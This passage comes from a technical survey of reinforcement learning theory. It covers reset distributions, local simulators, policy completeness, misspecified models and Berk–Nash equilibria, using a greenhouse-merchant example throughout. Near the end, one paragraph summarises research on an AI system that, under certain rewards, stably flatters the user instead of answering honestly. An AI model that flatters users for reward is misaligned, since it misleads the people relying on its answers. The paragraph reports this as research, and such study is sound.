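where $x$ is a state at step $h$. It requires $\mu$ to cover whatever can follow any state, including states that no policy reaches. The three coefficients satisfy $C_{\mathrm{conc}}\le C_{\mathrm{all}}\le C_{\mathrm{push}}$ (if $\mu_1$ is the ordinary starting distribution), and the gaps can be large. Suppose a one-in-a-million cold snap always leads to the same reading the next day. If $\mu$ gives that reading a probability of one in a million, concentrability does not suffer, but $C_{\mathrm{push}}$ is at least a million.

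*Coverability* is the concentrability of the best possible reset distribution, whether or not the learner has access to it:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_h\ \min_{\mu_h}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(x)}{\mu_h(x)} .$$

The best $\mu_h$ gives each state a weight proportional to the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches it. The coefficient therefore equals the sum of those probabilities, which is how coverability entered the analysis of POPLER. (That sum ran over state-action pairs, which changes it by at most a factor of $A$.)

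### A simulator does not find the good states

With a local simulator, the spanning capacity of the policy class governs how many samples a learner needs in the worst environment, and this capacity is exponential in the horizon for many useful classes. Jia and colleagues left open whether a learner could do better in environments with low coverability. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it cannot, even with a full generative model.

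Their counterexample is a *Block MDP*, an environment with a few hidden states and a very large number of possible observations. No two states can produce the same observation, so each observation determines the state, but the learner doesn't know which observations belong to which state.

Suppose the greenhouse is again a combination lock. It is on track until the merchant departs from the secret heating schedule and spoiled from then on, and the merchant earns a reward only by following the schedule to the end of the season. Coverability is 2, because a reset distribution that picks each condition half the time would cover everything. But each day after the first has $2^H$ on-track readings and $2^{2H}$ spoiled ones, so a merchant who names readings at random finds an on-track one about once in $2^H$ tries. Returning to an earlier reading and trying both actions doesn't help either. The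 two new readings look equally unfamiliar, and the merchant could tell them apart only by completing the secret schedule from each.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an example in which $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples are necessary to come within 1/8 of the best policy's value. The policy class contains an optimal policy, so misspecification does not explain the bound. This bound and the later ones for reset distributions apply to deterministic algorithms that output a member of the class.

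A learner with a class of value functions can do better. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) gave an algorithm, SimGolf, that uses a local simulator. If the learner's class $\mathcal F$ contains the $Q$-function of the optimal policy, SimGolf needs a number of samples polynomial in the coverability, the horizon and $\ln|\mathcal F|$. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because a suitable $\mathcal F$ for the greenhouse would need a function for every way of assigning readings to conditions, so $\ln|\mathcal F|$ would be exponential in $H$.

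### Policy completeness

A reset distribution supplies the on-track readings directly. The classical way to use one is Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which James Bagnell and colleagues introduced in 2003. The merchant starts with the last day, draws states from $\mu_H$, tries random actions, and keeps the rule from the class that would have earned the most. For the day before, the merchant does the same with states from $\mu_{H-1}$, following each random action with the rule already chosen for the last day. Each day is then a problem with a horizon of 1, so random actions multiply the number of samples needed by only $A$ instead of $A^H$.

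The guarantee for PSDP requires *policy completeness*. For every policy $\pi$ in the class and every day, the class must contain a policy that takes the best action in every state on that day, given that $\pi$ makes all the later choices. If so, the total loss is at most $H\,C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ times the estimation error of a single day. It follows that about

$$\frac{A\,H^3\,C_{\mathrm{conc}}^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

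episodes are enough, up to constants and further logarithms.

Completeness is stronger than policy realizability, which requires only that the class contain a policy that is optimal in every state. PSDP needs the stronger condition because it chooses each day's rule to suit the rules it has already learned for later days, which may not be optimal. A two-day season, simplified from an example by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, shows what can go wrong. The merchant considers only fixed schedules. Under $\mu_1$, the greenhouse is equally likely to be normal or frosty, although real seasons always start normal.

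| First day | Reward if normal | Reward if frosty |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.5 | 1 if the merchant also heats on day 2, otherwise 0 |
| Don't heat | 0 | 0.9 |

Heating on both days is optimal from either start, so the class is realizable. But $\mu_2$ need only cover states that follow a normal start, where heating on day 2 makes no difference, so PSDP may choose not to heat that day. Given that choice, heating on day 1 earns an average of 0.25 over the two starts, while not heating earns 0.45. PSDP therefore doesn't heat on day 1 either, and in a real season it earns 0 instead of 0.5, however much data it has.

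Conservative Policy Iteration (CPI), which mixes a little of a new policy into the current one, fails here too. It stops when no policy in the class noticeably improves on the current policy, averaged over the states the current policy visits from the reset distribution. If the merchant starts with "never heat", switching to heat on the first day looks worse and switching on the second makes no difference, so CPI stops immediately.

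For some methods, the gradient dominance condition of Sherman and colleagues can replace completeness. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) shows that closure conditions like completeness imply gradient dominance if the class also meets a regularity condition.

### Resets without realizability

Without assumptions about the policy class, a good reset distribution is not enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples may be necessary even when $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ is only 6.

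The construction adds a third condition, a decoy, to the greenhouse with the secret schedule. A normal season starts on track. It always succeeds if the merchant follows the schedule to the end, and fails if the only mistake is on the last day. After any earlier mistake, it succeeds half the time. The decoy also responds to the schedule, but the last day's action has the opposite effect. The decoy never occurs in a normal season, but the reset distribution includes it.

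Suppose a reset finds the greenhouse on track with probability $\tfrac14$, in the decoy condition with probability $\tfrac14$ and spoiled with probability $\tfrac12$. If the merchant follows the secret schedule from there, the crop succeeds with probability $\tfrac14+0+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. If the merchant gets only the last day wrong, the probability is $0+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. Any other schedule spoils the greenhouse, and the probability is again $\tfrac12$. The merchant therefore learns nothing about the schedule from resets and has to guess it from normal seasons.

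In this example, the secret schedule earns the highest possible reward in a normal season. The class fails to be realizable only because an optimal policy would also have to act correctly in the decoy condition. Misspecification in states that never occur is enough to make the resets useless.

### Resets with a realizable class

Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether realizability without completeness would help. Li settled this question in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Pro. The answer depends on which coverage coefficient is bounded.

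With all-policy concentrability, learning can still take exponentially many episodes even when the class is realizable. Li constructs environments with $C_{\mathrm{all}}\le4$ and a realizable class that require $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes. In a normal season, only the first half of the secret schedule affects the reward. The merchant can't learn that half backwards by starting from resets in the middle of the season. Resets in the second half give rewards of 1/2 and 0 equally often, whatever the merchant does, and a reset in the first half gives a different distribution of rewards only if the merchant also follows the secret schedule through the second half.

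This works because $\mu$ leaves out a hidden condition that normal seasons never reach but some resets lead to. Bounded pushforward concentrability rules out this omission and reduces the number of samples needed to $\exp(\Theta(\sqrt H))$ when the number of actions and $C_{\mathrm{push}}$ are fixed.

The algorithm that achieves this, BlockPSDP, learns several days at a time. It divides the season into $K$ blocks of $L=H/K$ days and works backwards:

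1. Draw a state from the reset distribution for the first day of the block.
2. Take random actions until the block ends, then follow the rules already learned for later blocks.
3. After enough such episodes, use importance sampling to estimate how well each policy in the class would have done within the block, and keep the best.

Let $e_k$ be the average loss from following the learned rules instead of the optimal policy from the start of block $k$ onward, over states drawn from $\mu$. If $\eta$ is the estimation error within one block, then

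$$e_k\ \le\ \eta+C_{\mathrm{push}}\,e_{k+1}.$$

The factor $C_{\mathrm{push}}$ appears because the learner measured the later loss on states drawn from $\mu$, while the optimal policy reaches the next block through a real transition. This step requires realizability. An optimal policy does at least as well as the learned rules from every state, so the loss is never negative, and changing the distribution of states multiplies its average by at most $C_{\mathrm{push}}$. If the comparison were with the best policy in the class instead, the learned rules might do better from some states and worse from others. The average loss under $\mu$ could then be near zero even if the loss were large on the states that policy reaches.

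Applying the inequality block by block gives a total loss of at most $K\,C_{\mathrm{push}}^{K-1}\eta$. Importance sampling over $L$ days needs about $A^L/\eta^2$ episodes, so the total is of order

$$A^{L}\,C_{\mathrm{push}}^{2(K-1)}\cdot\frac{K^3\ln(K|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Longer blocks increase the first factor and decrease the second. For a 100-day season with two actions and $C_{\mathrm{push}}=4$, their product is as follows.

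| Days per block | Blocks | $A^L\,C_{\mathrm{push}}^{2(K-1)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $2^{397}$ |
| 10 | 10 | $2^{46}$ |
| 20 | 5 | $2^{36}$ |
| 100 | 1 | $2^{100}$ |

Blocks of one day give PSDP, and a single block gives ordinary importance sampling. The exponent is smallest when $L=\sqrt{2H\ln C_{\mathrm{push}}/\ln A}$, which is 20 days here. Li takes $L=\sqrt H$, which scales the same way with the horizon. Even with the best choice, the product is about 70 billion, not counting the factors for accuracy and confidence.

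No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt H$ in the exponent in general. In Li's matching lower bound, the same secret schedule of $\sqrt H$ days repeats in $\sqrt H$ blocks. A learner can guess the schedule, which takes about $2^{\sqrt H}$ tries, or use resets near the end of the season to look for evidence. But the reward signal gets four times weaker with each block, so detecting it in the last block also takes a number of episodes exponential in $\sqrt H$.

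The agnostic lower bound of $2^{\Omega(H)}$ also holds when pushforward concentrability is bounded, so dropping realizability under this kind of coverage raises the exponent from order $\sqrt H$ to order $H$.

### Both kinds of reset together

A local simulator would have solved the problem with the decoy. The merchant could return to the same last-day reading many times and try both actions. On-track and decoy readings respond in opposite ways, so the merchant could sort the last day's readings, then use them to sort the previous day's, and so on.

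Krishnamurthy and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets), which works for any policy class in a Block MDP. It builds a *policy emulator*, a small artificial MDP in which every policy in the class has nearly its true value:

$$\bigl|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi\bigr|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi .$$

The emulator only has to get the values of the policies right. Predicting the next reading accurately would take far too much data when there are millions of possible readings.

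1. For each day, draw a sample of readings from the reset distribution. These are the emulator's states. Return to each one repeatedly with the local simulator to estimate the immediate reward of each action.
2. Work backwards from the last day. For each stored reading and action, use the simulator to sample some readings for the next day. Most of these will be new, so the emulator needs to know which stored readings they resemble.
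3. For every pair of stored readings, find the policy whose estimated values from the two differ most. Run these "test policies" from each new reading, and link the reading to the stored ones whose values it matches.
4. Choose transition probabilities that give each linked group its observed share. Within each group, every policy in the class must also take each action about as often on the stored readings as on the new ones.
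5. Check the emulator's values for the next set of test policies against real episodes. If one is wrong, find and correct the faulty transitions, then resume from the latest day affected.
6. When the first day is done, output the policy with the highest value in the emulator.

Step 3 avoids running every policy from every new reading. If a new reading passes the test between two stored readings on both sides, those two have nearly the same value under the policy that separates them most, and so under all the others. Linking the new reading to the wrong one therefore does little harm. Step 5 stops errors from accumulating, since an undetected error in the test policies' values could double each day.

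Each kind of reset does a separate job here. The reset distribution provides representative readings without exploration, and the local simulator makes it possible to measure values from one particular reading. With $S$ hidden conditions, the number of episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{push}}^4\,S^{24}A^{30}H^{39}}{\varepsilon^{18}},$$

ignoring logarithms, including that of $|\Pi|$. This is polynomial in the horizon, and the class doesn't have to contain a good policy. But for three conditions, two actions, $C_{\mathrm{push}}=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is lower than the one for completely random actions only if the season lasts more than about 475 days.

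The theorem assumes the environment is a Block MDP. Unlike earlier methods for Block MDPs, PLHR doesn't need a class of maps from readings to conditions that includes the true one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that small policy emulators exist for any environment in which some reset distribution has a low $C_{\mathrm{push}}$, but nobody knows how to build them efficiently outside Block MDPs.

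### Asking an expert

Jia and colleagues also asked whether an expert who reports action values could remove the dependence on spanning capacity. Here the learner tries to do nearly as well as the expert, who need not be optimal. Li's thesis shows that the answer depends on whether the expert's policy is in the policy class.

If it is, an existing algorithm called AggreVaTe learns cheaply. In each round it draws a policy according to its current weights, runs that policy until a randomly chosen day, and asks the expert for the value of every action in the state it has reached. It then updates the weights of all policies by exponential weights, favouring those that would have chosen highly rated actions. The expert's answers score every policy in the class at once, much as one sowing scored every threshold. The proof uses an identity called the performance difference lemma:

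$$V^{\pi_\circ}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Bigl[Q^{\pi_\circ}(x,\pi_\circ(x))-Q^{\pi_\circ}(x,\pi(x))\Bigr].$$

The states on the right come from the learner's own policy, so the learner can collect them. Exponential weights does nearly as well on these states as the best policy in the class. If the class contains the expert's policy, that best policy does at least as well as the expert. The number of episodes is of order $H^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, with $A$ questions per episode, and doesn't depend on spanning capacity. For a million policies and a 30-day season, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1.5 million episodes, up to a constant.

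If the expert's policy is not in the class, the expert's answers can be accurate but useless. Suppose one secret schedule earns a reward of 1 on the second-to-last day. Almost any other sequence of actions leads to a last day on which one of two actions saves the crop, and the right action depends irregularly on the reading. The expert knows the pattern, but the merchant's policies are all fixed schedules, which ignore the reading. On nearly every earlier day, the expert reports a value of 1 for both actions, because the expert could still save the crop. These reports don't help the merchant, who needs to know what the fixed schedules can achieve from there.

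Li shows that any learner then needs a number of expert questions or simulator queries at least proportional to the spanning capacity, which can be as large as $2^H$. This holds even though the secret schedule earns exactly as much as the expert. So a learner is not guaranteed to need few questions or queries just because some policy in its class matches the expert's reward.

A different measure of misspecification allows an agnostic guarantee. Li cites a result for learning from recorded demonstrations with the $\rho$-estimator, the method that prevented error amplification in misspecified next-token learning. The learned policy's loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of the Hellinger distance between the distributions of episodes produced by the expert and by the closest policy in the class, plus estimation error. That distance can be large even when the two policies earn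 the same reward.

The table compares how hard learning is with each kind of help. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $\ln|\Pi|$ and any coverage coefficient or number of hidden conditions listed in that row. The other entries are worst cases.

| Help | Agnostic | Realizable class | Policy completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local simulator, low coverability | $2^{\Omega(H)}$ | $2^{\Omega(H)}$ | $2^{\Omega(H)}$ |
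| Reset distribution, bounded $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ | $2^{\Omega(H)}$ | $2^{\Omega(H)}$ | Polynomial |
| Reset distribution, bounded $C_{\mathrm{push}}$ | $2^{\Omega(H)}$ | $\exp(\Theta(\sqrt H))$ | Polynomial |
| Hybrid resets in a Block MDP, bounded $C_{\mathrm{push}}$ | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Expert who reports action values | At least linear in spanning capacity | Polynomial if the class contains the expert's policy | Same as for a realizable class |

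## What happens when an agent plans with a model that is slightly wrong?

If a learner's class of value functions or environment models contains the true one, the number of episodes it needs can fall from exponential in the horizon to polynomial. If even the best member of the class is slightly wrong, the learner can again need exponentially many episodes, unless it accepts a loss many times larger than the model's error. An agent's choices also affect which situations it gets into, so it may end up in the ones its model describes worst.

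### A small error can hide the reward

Suppose the merchant describes each pair of greenhouse state and heating choice by $d$ measurements, called features, and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that if the environment is deterministic and some weights give the optimal action values $Q^*$ exactly, the merchant can learn the optimal policy in a polynomial number of episodes. Roughly, observations give linear equations for the weights, and $d$ independent equations determine them.

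If the best weighted sum is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the loss looks limited at first. A merchant who plans with that sum can overrate the chosen action by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$, and so loses at most $2\varepsilon$ a day, or $2H\varepsilon$ over a season of $H$ days. For discounted rewards, Singh and Yee (1994) bound the loss by $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the values of states. With $\gamma=0.99$, a 1% error can cause a loss of at most 198%, a bound that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls pessimistic but finite.

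Both bounds assume that the merchant already has the weights. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that finding them can take exponentially many episodes. Its environment is a combination lock shaped like a binary tree, with a reward of 1 at a single final state and 0 everywhere else. Each state's features are a random vector of length 1. In many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two different vectors is close to 0, while that of a vector with itself is 1. If each day's weights equal the features of that day's state on the winning path, the weighted sum is 1 at that state and close to 0 at all the others, which is nearly the optimal value function.

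For a billion final states and an error of at most 0.1, about 17,000 features are enough. (An exact fit would need a feature for every final state.) Anyone who had the right weights would act optimally, but the features carry no information about where the reward is. The merchant has to try the final states one after another, even with full knowledge of the transitions. In general, Du and colleagues show that the number of episodes is at least of order

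$$\min\bigl(2^H,\ e^{d\varepsilon^2/16}\bigr),$$

and that this holds even if the values of every policy, not just the optimal one, are within $\varepsilon$ of a weighted sum.

A learner that models transitions instead of values also fails on the same tree if its model is only accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on each separate transition probability. This kind of accuracy is weak because, with a billion possible next states, a model can put nearly all the probability on the wrong states and still be off by very little at each one. Polynomial guarantees exist for models that are close to the truth in total variation distance.

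### Settling for a larger error

How hard the problem is depends on how good an action the learner insists on finding. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, showed this first for a single decision. Suppose the merchant is choosing among a vast number of seed treatments, each with $d$ features, and the reward of every treatment is within $\varepsilon$ of some weighted sum. Tests have no noise. For some sets of features, finding a treatment within $\Delta$ of the best takes at least

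$$\frac12\exp\Bigl(\frac{d-1}{8}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\Delta^2}\Bigr)$$

tests. But for any set of features, $4d\ln\ln d+16$ tests are enough if $\Delta$ is larger than $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$.

With $d=1000$ features and $\varepsilon=0.001$, finding a treatment within 0.002 of the best can take 18 trillion tests, but finding one within 0.092 takes at most about 7,750, however many treatments there are. To get within 0.092, the merchant picks a small set of treatments whose features cover all the directions in which treatments differ, tests each of them once, and fits the weights by least squares. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that such a set exists. Each test result may deviate from the weighted sum by $\varepsilon$, and when the merchant extrapolates to an untested treatment, these deviations can add up to an error of $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$.

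Ordinary regression avoids the factor of $\sqrt d$. With $n$ random examples, its expected squared error on fresh inputs from the same distribution is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$. But this is an average over inputs, so a learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimate may pick one whose error is far above average.

Lattimore and colleagues extend the positive result to discounted reinforcement learning with a generative model, on the condition that the action values of every policy are within $\varepsilon$ of a weighted sum. The learner simulates its current policy from a small set of state-action pairs, extends the results to all other pairs by least squares, switches to the policy that looks best, and repeats. Its final loss is at most of order

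$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

after about $d/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ samples, ignoring logarithms.

This guarantee is compatible with the binary tree, which needs $2^H$ episodes only when $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. In that case $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is at least of order $\sqrt H$, which is more than the largest possible reward, so the guarantee is empty. It becomes useful when $\varepsilon$ is well below $(1-\gamma)^2/\sqrt d$. Adding features therefore improves the guarantee only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$.

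Misspecification does less harm when the learner only has to evaluate a fixed policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) shows that the estimate's long-run error, averaged over the states the policy visits, is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times that of the best weighted sum of features, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. This factor doesn't depend on the number of features. If the learner also has to improve its policy, misspecification generally causes some loss in every episode. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) includes a regret term for this loss that is proportional to the number of episodes, and notes that such a term is unavoidable in general.

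### When the optimal values are exactly linear

The positive result of Lattimore and colleagues requires the values of all policies to be nearly linear. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that exactly linear optimal values are not enough on their own. Even with a generative model, a learner may need at least on the order of $\min(e^{cd},2^H)$ queries for some constant $c$.

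In this construction, one secret action earns an immediate reward and ends the episode. At the first step it is better than any other action by at least 1/4. The other actions earn nothing until the last step, when they have a tiny chance of a reward that depends slightly on which action is the secret one. The differences in value shrink by a factor of at least 1.5 with each step, so in a 100-step episode the chance of the last reward is less than one in $10^{18}$. The merchant can either try all the actions, whose number is exponential in $d$, or wait for that reward.

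Linearity doesn't help because it is a property of the optimal values, and the merchant observes only rewards. To measure the optimal value of an action, the merchant would have to act optimally afterwards, which requires knowing the secret action. A learner can work backwards from the last step, fitting weights to its own estimates of later values. But the error in each fit becomes misspecification in the next, which can multiply it by about $\sqrt{2d}$, so the known guarantee for this method needs a number of queries that grows like $(2d)^H$.

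The construction depends on the huge number of actions, but that number alone does not explain the difficulty, since the result of Lattimore and colleagues holds for any number of actions. Randomness also matters, because when rewards and transitions are both deterministic, Wen and Van Roy's method chooses suboptimally at most $d$ times.

### Errors concentrated where the agent goes

A model can also be accurate on average over its training data but inaccurate on the inputs an agent later meets. Suppose the merchant has two curves for predicting yield from temperature. The first is 0.05 too high everywhere. The second is exactly right for 96% of the training temperatures and just under 0.25 too high for the rest. The first curve's average squared error is 0.0025 and the second's is slightly lower, so with enough data least squares picks the second. If the next season's temperatures all fall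 where the second curve is wrong, its squared error will be about 0.0625, 25 times the first curve's.

Amortila and colleagues use the term misspecification amplification for the way a small error in the model class can grow when the inputs change. They assume that some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, and that no input becomes more than $C$ times as likely as it was in training. Even with unlimited data, least squares can then have a squared error as large as $C\varepsilon^2$ on the new inputs, although that function's squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

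Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares two curves only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, such as $3\varepsilon$. The merchant's curves differ by 0.15 or more only at the bad temperatures, and the first curve is clearly better there. With a larger class, the method chooses the curve whose worst result against any other curve is least bad. Its long-run squared error is of order $\varepsilon^2$, whatever the value of $C$, and it requires no information about the new inputs.

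Amortila and colleagues also replaced least squares with this method in two existing reinforcement learning algorithms. This eliminates amplification when learning from recorded data if concentrability is bounded, and when learning online if coverability is bounded.

The method requires the class to contain a function that is close to the truth at every input. If the function is only guaranteed to have small average squared error, the class might contain nothing but the merchant's second curve, and any learner that outputs a member of the class will have its error amplified. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound for learning a policy from recorded rewards under average squared error, and this bound also applies to learners whose output lies outside the class.

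### Learning a model from the planner's own mistakes

We should expect this kind of shift when an agent plans, because the planner looks for actions with a low predicted cost, and the model may badly undersestimate the cost in regions where it had little training data. The search then favors actions that lead to those regions. Ross and Bagnell (2012) worked out how much this matters and how to prevent it in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

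They first consider a batch method, which samples states and actions from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, fits a model and plans with it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total discounted cost of a policy, and let $c_\pi$ be the concentrability coefficient of $\pi$ alone with respect to $\nu$, taken over state-action pairs. If the planning is exact, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi')+\frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot e_\nu$$

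for every competing policy $\pi'$. Here $R$ is the range of the one-step costs, and $e_\nu$ is twice the average total variation distance between the model's predictions and the true transitions under $\nu$. The factor $c_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because nobody can compete with a policy that goes where the data never do. The trouble is $c_{\hat\pi}$, which depends on a policy that the merchant doesn't know when collecting the data, and it may be infinite.

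Their remedy adapts DAgger, an earlier method for imitating experts:

1. Plan with the current model.
2. Collect new data, half from $\nu$ and half by running the resulting policy in the real system.
3. Fit the model again to all the data so far, and repeat.

If a model wrongly predicts that strong heating is harmless, the planner heats strongly, and the results go into the next fit. We can view this as online learning in which the planner acts as the adversary: the learner picks a model, and the planner's response determines the data on which that model will be scored. A no-regret algorithm handles any such sequence. The best policy found therefore satisfies the same kind of bound without $c_{\hat\pi}$:

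$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi')+c_{\pi'}\cdot\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bigl(e_{\text{model}}+\text{average regret}\bigr),$$

where $e_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the best single model in the class on all the collected data, and the average regret goes to zero.

This is an agnostic guarantee for learning a model. Either the agent finds a policy nearly as good as any that $\nu$ covers well, or no model in the class predicts the collected data accurately, in which case the merchant needs a better class. The guarantee does not escape the exponential lower bounds, because in a combination lock $\nu$ would have to include the secret schedule. The bound also magnifies model error. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs between 0 and 1 and perfect coverage, a model error of 0.001 allows an excess cost of about 10, out of a maximum possible total of 100.

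Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. They ran two hovering tests, one with a control delay that the model class could not represent. In both tests, the iterative method worked with all three exploration distributions they tried, while the batch method worked with only one. The iterative method eventually did better than the expert controller that supplied some of the data. An older method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved for a while and then stalled.

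### A price that never settles

In Ross and Bagnell's method, half the data always come from the same source. A Bayesian agent that always takes the action that looks best has no such fixed source. Its actions determine its data, which determine its beliefs and therefore its next actions. Berk's theorem describes where beliefs end up when the data come from a fixed process, but here the process changes with the agent's behaviour.

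*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the example of a merchant who sells seed each day at a price of 2 or 10, with no costs. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The merchant believes that average sales at price $x$ are $a-bx$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values, $a=42$ and $b=4$, are just outside these ranges.

| | Average sales at 2 | Average sales at 10 | Revenue at 2 | Revenue at 10 |
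|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| Best fit if the price is always 2 ($a=40$, $b=3$) | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| One best fit if the price is always 10 ($a=35$, $b=3.3$) | 28.4 | 2 | 56.8 | 20 |

A merchant who always charges 2 comes to believe that 10 would bring in more, and one who always charges 10 comes to believe that 2 would, so neither price can last. (When the price is always 10, several pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit equally well, but they all favour the low price.) In 1991, Yaw Nyarko showed that a special case of this problem has no steady state with a single price.

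Esponda and Pouzo describe the long run with an equilibrium that allows for chance. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $x$, let $Q(\cdot\mid x)$ be the true distribution of results, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ be the distribution according to model $\theta$. The misfit of the model is

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x\sigma(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

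which counts errors about an action in proportion to how often the agent takes it. A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a strategy $\sigma$ together with a belief such that the strategy is optimal given the belief, and the belief puts all its weight on models that minimize $K(\sigma,\theta)$. With several players, these conditions apply to each of them. At least one equilibrium exists whenever the sets of actions and outcomes are finite and the models meet some mild conditions.

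The merchant's only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The best fit is then $a=40$ and $b=10/3$, so the merchant expects revenue of 66.7 at either price. Suppose the price has been 2 for 1000 days, and ignore chance variation in sales. The merchant switches to 10 and sells less than expected. After about 29 days, the fitted slope passes 10/3 and the low price looks better again. From then on, charging the high price about one day in 36 keeps the two options balanced, so the price keeps switching forever even though the merchant's belief settles down.

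The true average revenue is also 66.7, only 2% below the best possible, but the loss is permanent. A merchant with no model of demand who ran the bandit algorithm Exp3 on the two prices would earn less at first but more in the long run, because Exp3's average regret goes to zero.

### Errors that confirm themselves

A wrong belief can also be stable. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean, and expects the second performance to equal the first plus some effect of the feedback. Criticized students have mostly done badly and tend to improve, while praised students tend to get worse. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

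Suppose the instructor wants good second performances but incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback, equal to 1.8 times the distance of the first performance from the average (in standard deviations). In equilibrium, the instructor praises only the top 16% of students, believing that criticism raises performance by 0.28 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.53. Criticizing good work lowers the instructor's utility by 0.29 per student on average and achieves nothing. Seeing more students doesn't correct these beliefs, because every new student fits the same pattern.

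The instructor keeps using both kinds of feedback, so this is not a failure to explore. Economists already had a concept, self-confirming equilibrium, for agents who are wrong only about actions they never take. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains how it differs from Berk–Nash equilibrium. A self-confirming equilibrium requires beliefs to match what the agent observes, while a Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the best fit available, even if that fit is poor.

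Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random changes to the payoffs. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, and an agent that optimizes exactly may be unable to reach some equilibria from any reasonable prior. Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack showed in 2021 that behaviour can converge only to a stricter kind of equilibrium, called uniform. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible limits further when there is a continuum of models. Convergence can be proved in particular cases. In the labour-market model of *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), beliefs about the one unknown quantity almost surely converge to a stable equilibrium value, and each such value has a positive probability of being the limit.

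*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the concept to an AI system that can either answer honestly or flatter the user. The reward structure has one parameter for each behaviour, $p_H$ for honesty and $p_S$ for flattery. If only one parameter exceeds 1/2, the corresponding behaviour is the only equilibrium. If both do, either behaviour can sustain itself, as the instructor's error does. If both are below 1/2, neither behaviour is stable and the best response alternates between them, like the merchant's price. With a correct model, exactly one behaviour would be stable unless the two parameters were equal.

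When several equilibria are possible, chance can decide between them. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under that model. In one case, the agent has two actions and two wrong models, and each model fits best when the agent takes the action that is best under it. The agent eventually settles on one action permanently, and the paper calculates the probability of each outcome.

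## What can a learner aim for when its environment is too complex to model?

A learner whose models are all wrong can settle permanently on a bad action or keep switching forever. One remedy is a class of models so large that it must include a correct one. Such a class can be defined mathematically, but no computer can use it, and a learner that is part of its environment cannot hold an exact model of that environment anyway. Vanessa Kosoy proposes instead that each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. The learner then aims for the reward that the true hypotheses guarantee, which may be much less than the best policy would earn.

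### A class of every computable process

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of forecasters that includes every process a computer can simulate. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. By the bound for countable mixtures, its total loss exceeds that of any forecaster with an $\ell$-bit program by at most $\ell$ bits, whatever the data.

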